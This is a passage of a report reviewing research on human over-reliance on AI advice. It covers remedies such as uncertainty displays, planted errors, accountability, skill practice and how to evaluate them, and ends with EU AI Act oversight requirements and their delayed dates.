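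The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often. But it did clearly better only than the "what if" group, not the group that had no questions, so this is weak evidence that asking questions helps. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group even had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly that the group with no questions had. In that analysis, people also did better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who got them accepted the most faulty drafts, so users' opinions are evidently a poor guide to which design works.

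Making answers easier to check may work better than requiring people to think more. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A link from each claim in a report to the page that supports it might meet that condition, but a second long argument for the same conclusion probably wouldn't.

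Raees and Papangelis sorted the influences in their 22 experiments by their effect on appropriate reliance.

| Effect | What the studies tried or examined |
|---|---|
| Positive | Forcing designs, deductive explanations, second opinions, cognitive effort |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations by example, explanations that list the features behind the advice, displays of uncertainty |

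The table is useful for finding ideas to test, but not for ranking them. Each entry rests on three studies at most, and difficult tasks are a circumstance employers have to cope with rather than a failed remedy.

### Second opinions and signs of doubt

A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two tools each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 10 scans in 100. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18 scans, and a doctor who rechecks those will look at nine of the first tool's ten errors. If the tools share half their errors, they will disagree on only 10 scans, which include five of the first tool's errors. On the other five, the second tool will confirm the first tool's wrong verdict. That could do harm, because quiz teams found it especially hard to correct a wrong answer that one of their AIs supported.

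A display of uncertainty takes less of the user's time, but it can help only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people got better at following the AI's advice only when it was right once the screen showed the AI's confidence. Everyone had first worked with the AI without that display, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Another group, given visual explanations at the same stage, did not improve significantly, so practice is less likely to explain all of the first group's gain.

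*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of presenting a language model's advice with 400 online workers, who answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of objects in pictures. The advice was wrong about half the time. For some participants, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. Others saw advice that left out the final answer, or advice with a reminder to verify it.

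On the law-school questions, only the reminder significantly improved how well people separated right advice from wrong. None of the three changes significantly improved accuracy. Each person answered just two questions of each type, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read the reminder after seeing it many times. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with alarms.

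### Keeping people watching

When people stop watching a reliable machine, an employer can plant errors for them to find. Airport security software already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener that the weapons were not real. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 items and the employer plants one in every 100, the person watching it will have about 11 errors to find per 1,000 items instead of one.

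Planted failures also measure how well people monitor. A supervisor who catches 40 out of 50 has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. This rate applies to real failures only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Staff who learn to recognise planted failures could score well and still miss the machine's own mistakes. Someone also has to remove every planted failure that staff miss before it does damage, and people who see more errors may start rejecting good output.

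There is some direct evidence that people check an automated aid more after seeing it fail. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. The experiment did not test whether failures planted in months of ordinary work would have the same effect.

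Another option is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in which varying the automation's reliability had kept people alert. They gave some participants manual control of the engine gauges for ten minutes, halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had not had manual control.

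Giving a person manual control for ten minutes has little downside in a simulator. In real work, the machine may do the task better than the person, and each handover can cause confusion about who is in control. An employer could return control to people only in quiet conditions, but they would then get no practice at taking over when conditions are bad.

### Giving people a reason to check

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants on accountability for checking AI output. In the first, people imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the shop's details. Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

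People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who did were more likely to accept the wrong posts. They were not clearly more likely to accept the correct posts, so there was no sign that greater care led people to reject good work. Two further experiments, one with 160 retail workers, produced the same pattern with other wrong output.

Le and Kunz's results don't establish their conclusion that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency. They varied the instructions, but their main analyses use how accountable people said they felt. A conscientious person may feel more accountable and check more carefully regardless of the instructions. In all three experiments, accountability was also linked to accepting errors only through reported complacency. For one of the wrong posts, the rest of the relationship was larger and in the opposite direction, although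 it could be due to chance. An employer therefore can't tell from these analyses how many more errors staff would catch if a manager held them accountable.

The last experiment suggests that it matters what people are accountable for. More complacent participants were more willing than others to accept a faulty AI-written letter about a warranty claim when they read that their employer would judge them on following procedure, but not when they read that it would judge them on results. If staff must tick a box to confirm each check, they might therefore tick it without checking much.

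Paying people for accuracy can also reduce their reliance on AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants rewarded in this way asked for AI advice less, overrode it more and gave more right answers. But the advice was usually wrong, so anyone who avoided it would have done better. The experiment therefore shows little about what such a reward would do where the advice is usually right.

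Colleagues' behavior may also affect over-reliance. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, ran a computer simulation of 400 people. A score for over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when the simulated people saw others accept AI answers unchecked and became more willing to do the same. Making colleagues' checks visible reversed the effect. The simulation assumes that people copy what they see, so it shows only what would happen if they do. An office could test this cheaply by displaying who checked each report.

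### Keeping skills in use

People who can no longer recognise an error won't catch it by paying closer attention. The obvious remedy is regular practice without the automation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate. But there is little evidence about how often people need to practise.

The Polish colonoscopy centres already had days without AI, so if lost skill caused the fall in detection there, those days were not enough to prevent it. Practice also has to cover the skills most likely to fade. For the airline pilots in the simulator study, those were navigation skills more than aircraft control.

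Practising unaided on real work can also lead to more mistakes. If a doctor finds 70 of every 100 tumours alone and 80 with a tool, working without the tool one day in ten would mean missing one more tumour in every 100 on average. The doctor could avoid this by practising on old scans with known results, or by reading each new scan alone before seeing the tool's marks. To find out how much practice is enough, a hospital could randomly assign doctors to practise weekly, monthly or not at all, then test them all without the tool after six months.

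Designers can discourage learners from handing the whole problem to an assistant. The guided mathematics tutor in Turkey did so by withholding answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left full answers available on request. They had 704 adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a test without AI. After each practice problem, some participants read feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked only for guidance or for no help, but one point if they had asked for the full answer.

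| Group | Practice problems with a full answer requested | Score on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Together, the two groups with feedback scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it. Their score was about the same as that of the people who had never had AI. The evidence that feedback improved scores is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which considers only an effect in the expected direction, and the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. The AI-only group also did not score clearly worse than the group without AI, so there may have been little harm to prevent.

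The points reduced how often people consulted the assistant but did not improve their test scores. Feedback changed how people used the assistant more than the points did. After requesting one full answer, people without feedback requested another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The test followed immediately, so it is not known whether the benefit lasted even a day.

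### Judging a remedy

A remedy can reduce over-reliance simply by making people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that explanations contrasting the AI's answer with an alternative reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Two ways of presenting advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show how this can reduce accuracy. The AI was right in 75% of trials under both.

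| Share of all trials | First presentation | Second presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| **Right decisions in total** | **61.7%** | **66.9%** |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Overrode right advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |

Someone who looked only at over-reliance would choose the first presentation. Per 100 trials, it prevents two harmful acceptances but leads people to reject 7.2 more pieces of good advice. This is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

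A study should therefore report how often people accept wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and how accurate their final decisions are. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, shows people arguments for the AI's advice when their trust is low and against it when their trust is high, then counts both kinds of error together. A single ratio can be misleading. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice scores 3, while someone who accepts 10% and 2% scores 5, despite rejecting most of the right advice.

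The balance also changes with the machine's accuracy. Suppose people using the forcing designs in the meal experiment behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time. In every 100 decisions, the designs would prevent about one error on the five wrong suggestions and cause nearly five on the 95 right ones. A 30-second wait per decision would also add 50 minutes. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the example shows why a remedy that works on an unreliable system needs a new test on a reliable one.

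An evaluation should count the time a remedy takes, even when the remedy improves accuracy, because the staff could have spent those 50 minutes checking the riskiest cases. A fair trial would give a comparison group the same extra time to use as it liked.

To test whether a remedy lasts, an employer could randomly assign some teams to use it for several months and plant the same number of errors in every team's work in the first week and the last. In most of the experiments described here, a warning would look effective even if people began ignoring it within a week. The employer also has to run the test in the job where it plans to use the remedy, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

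### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that employers use to choose between job applicants. Providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Providers must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. These duties apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice.

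As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July, delayed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028.

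Nobody appears to have shown how to measure compliance with the part about automation bias. A provider could train overseers and quiz them, but the quiz would test only whether they know about the bias, and knowing about it doesn't prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

A more informative test would use output with planted errors and compare a group of overseers who have the provider's safeguards with a group who don't. The provider would report how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. A regulator would still have to decide what error rates are acceptable and under what working conditions, because a system that passes with experienced staff who have ten minutes per case might fail with new staff who have one minute.
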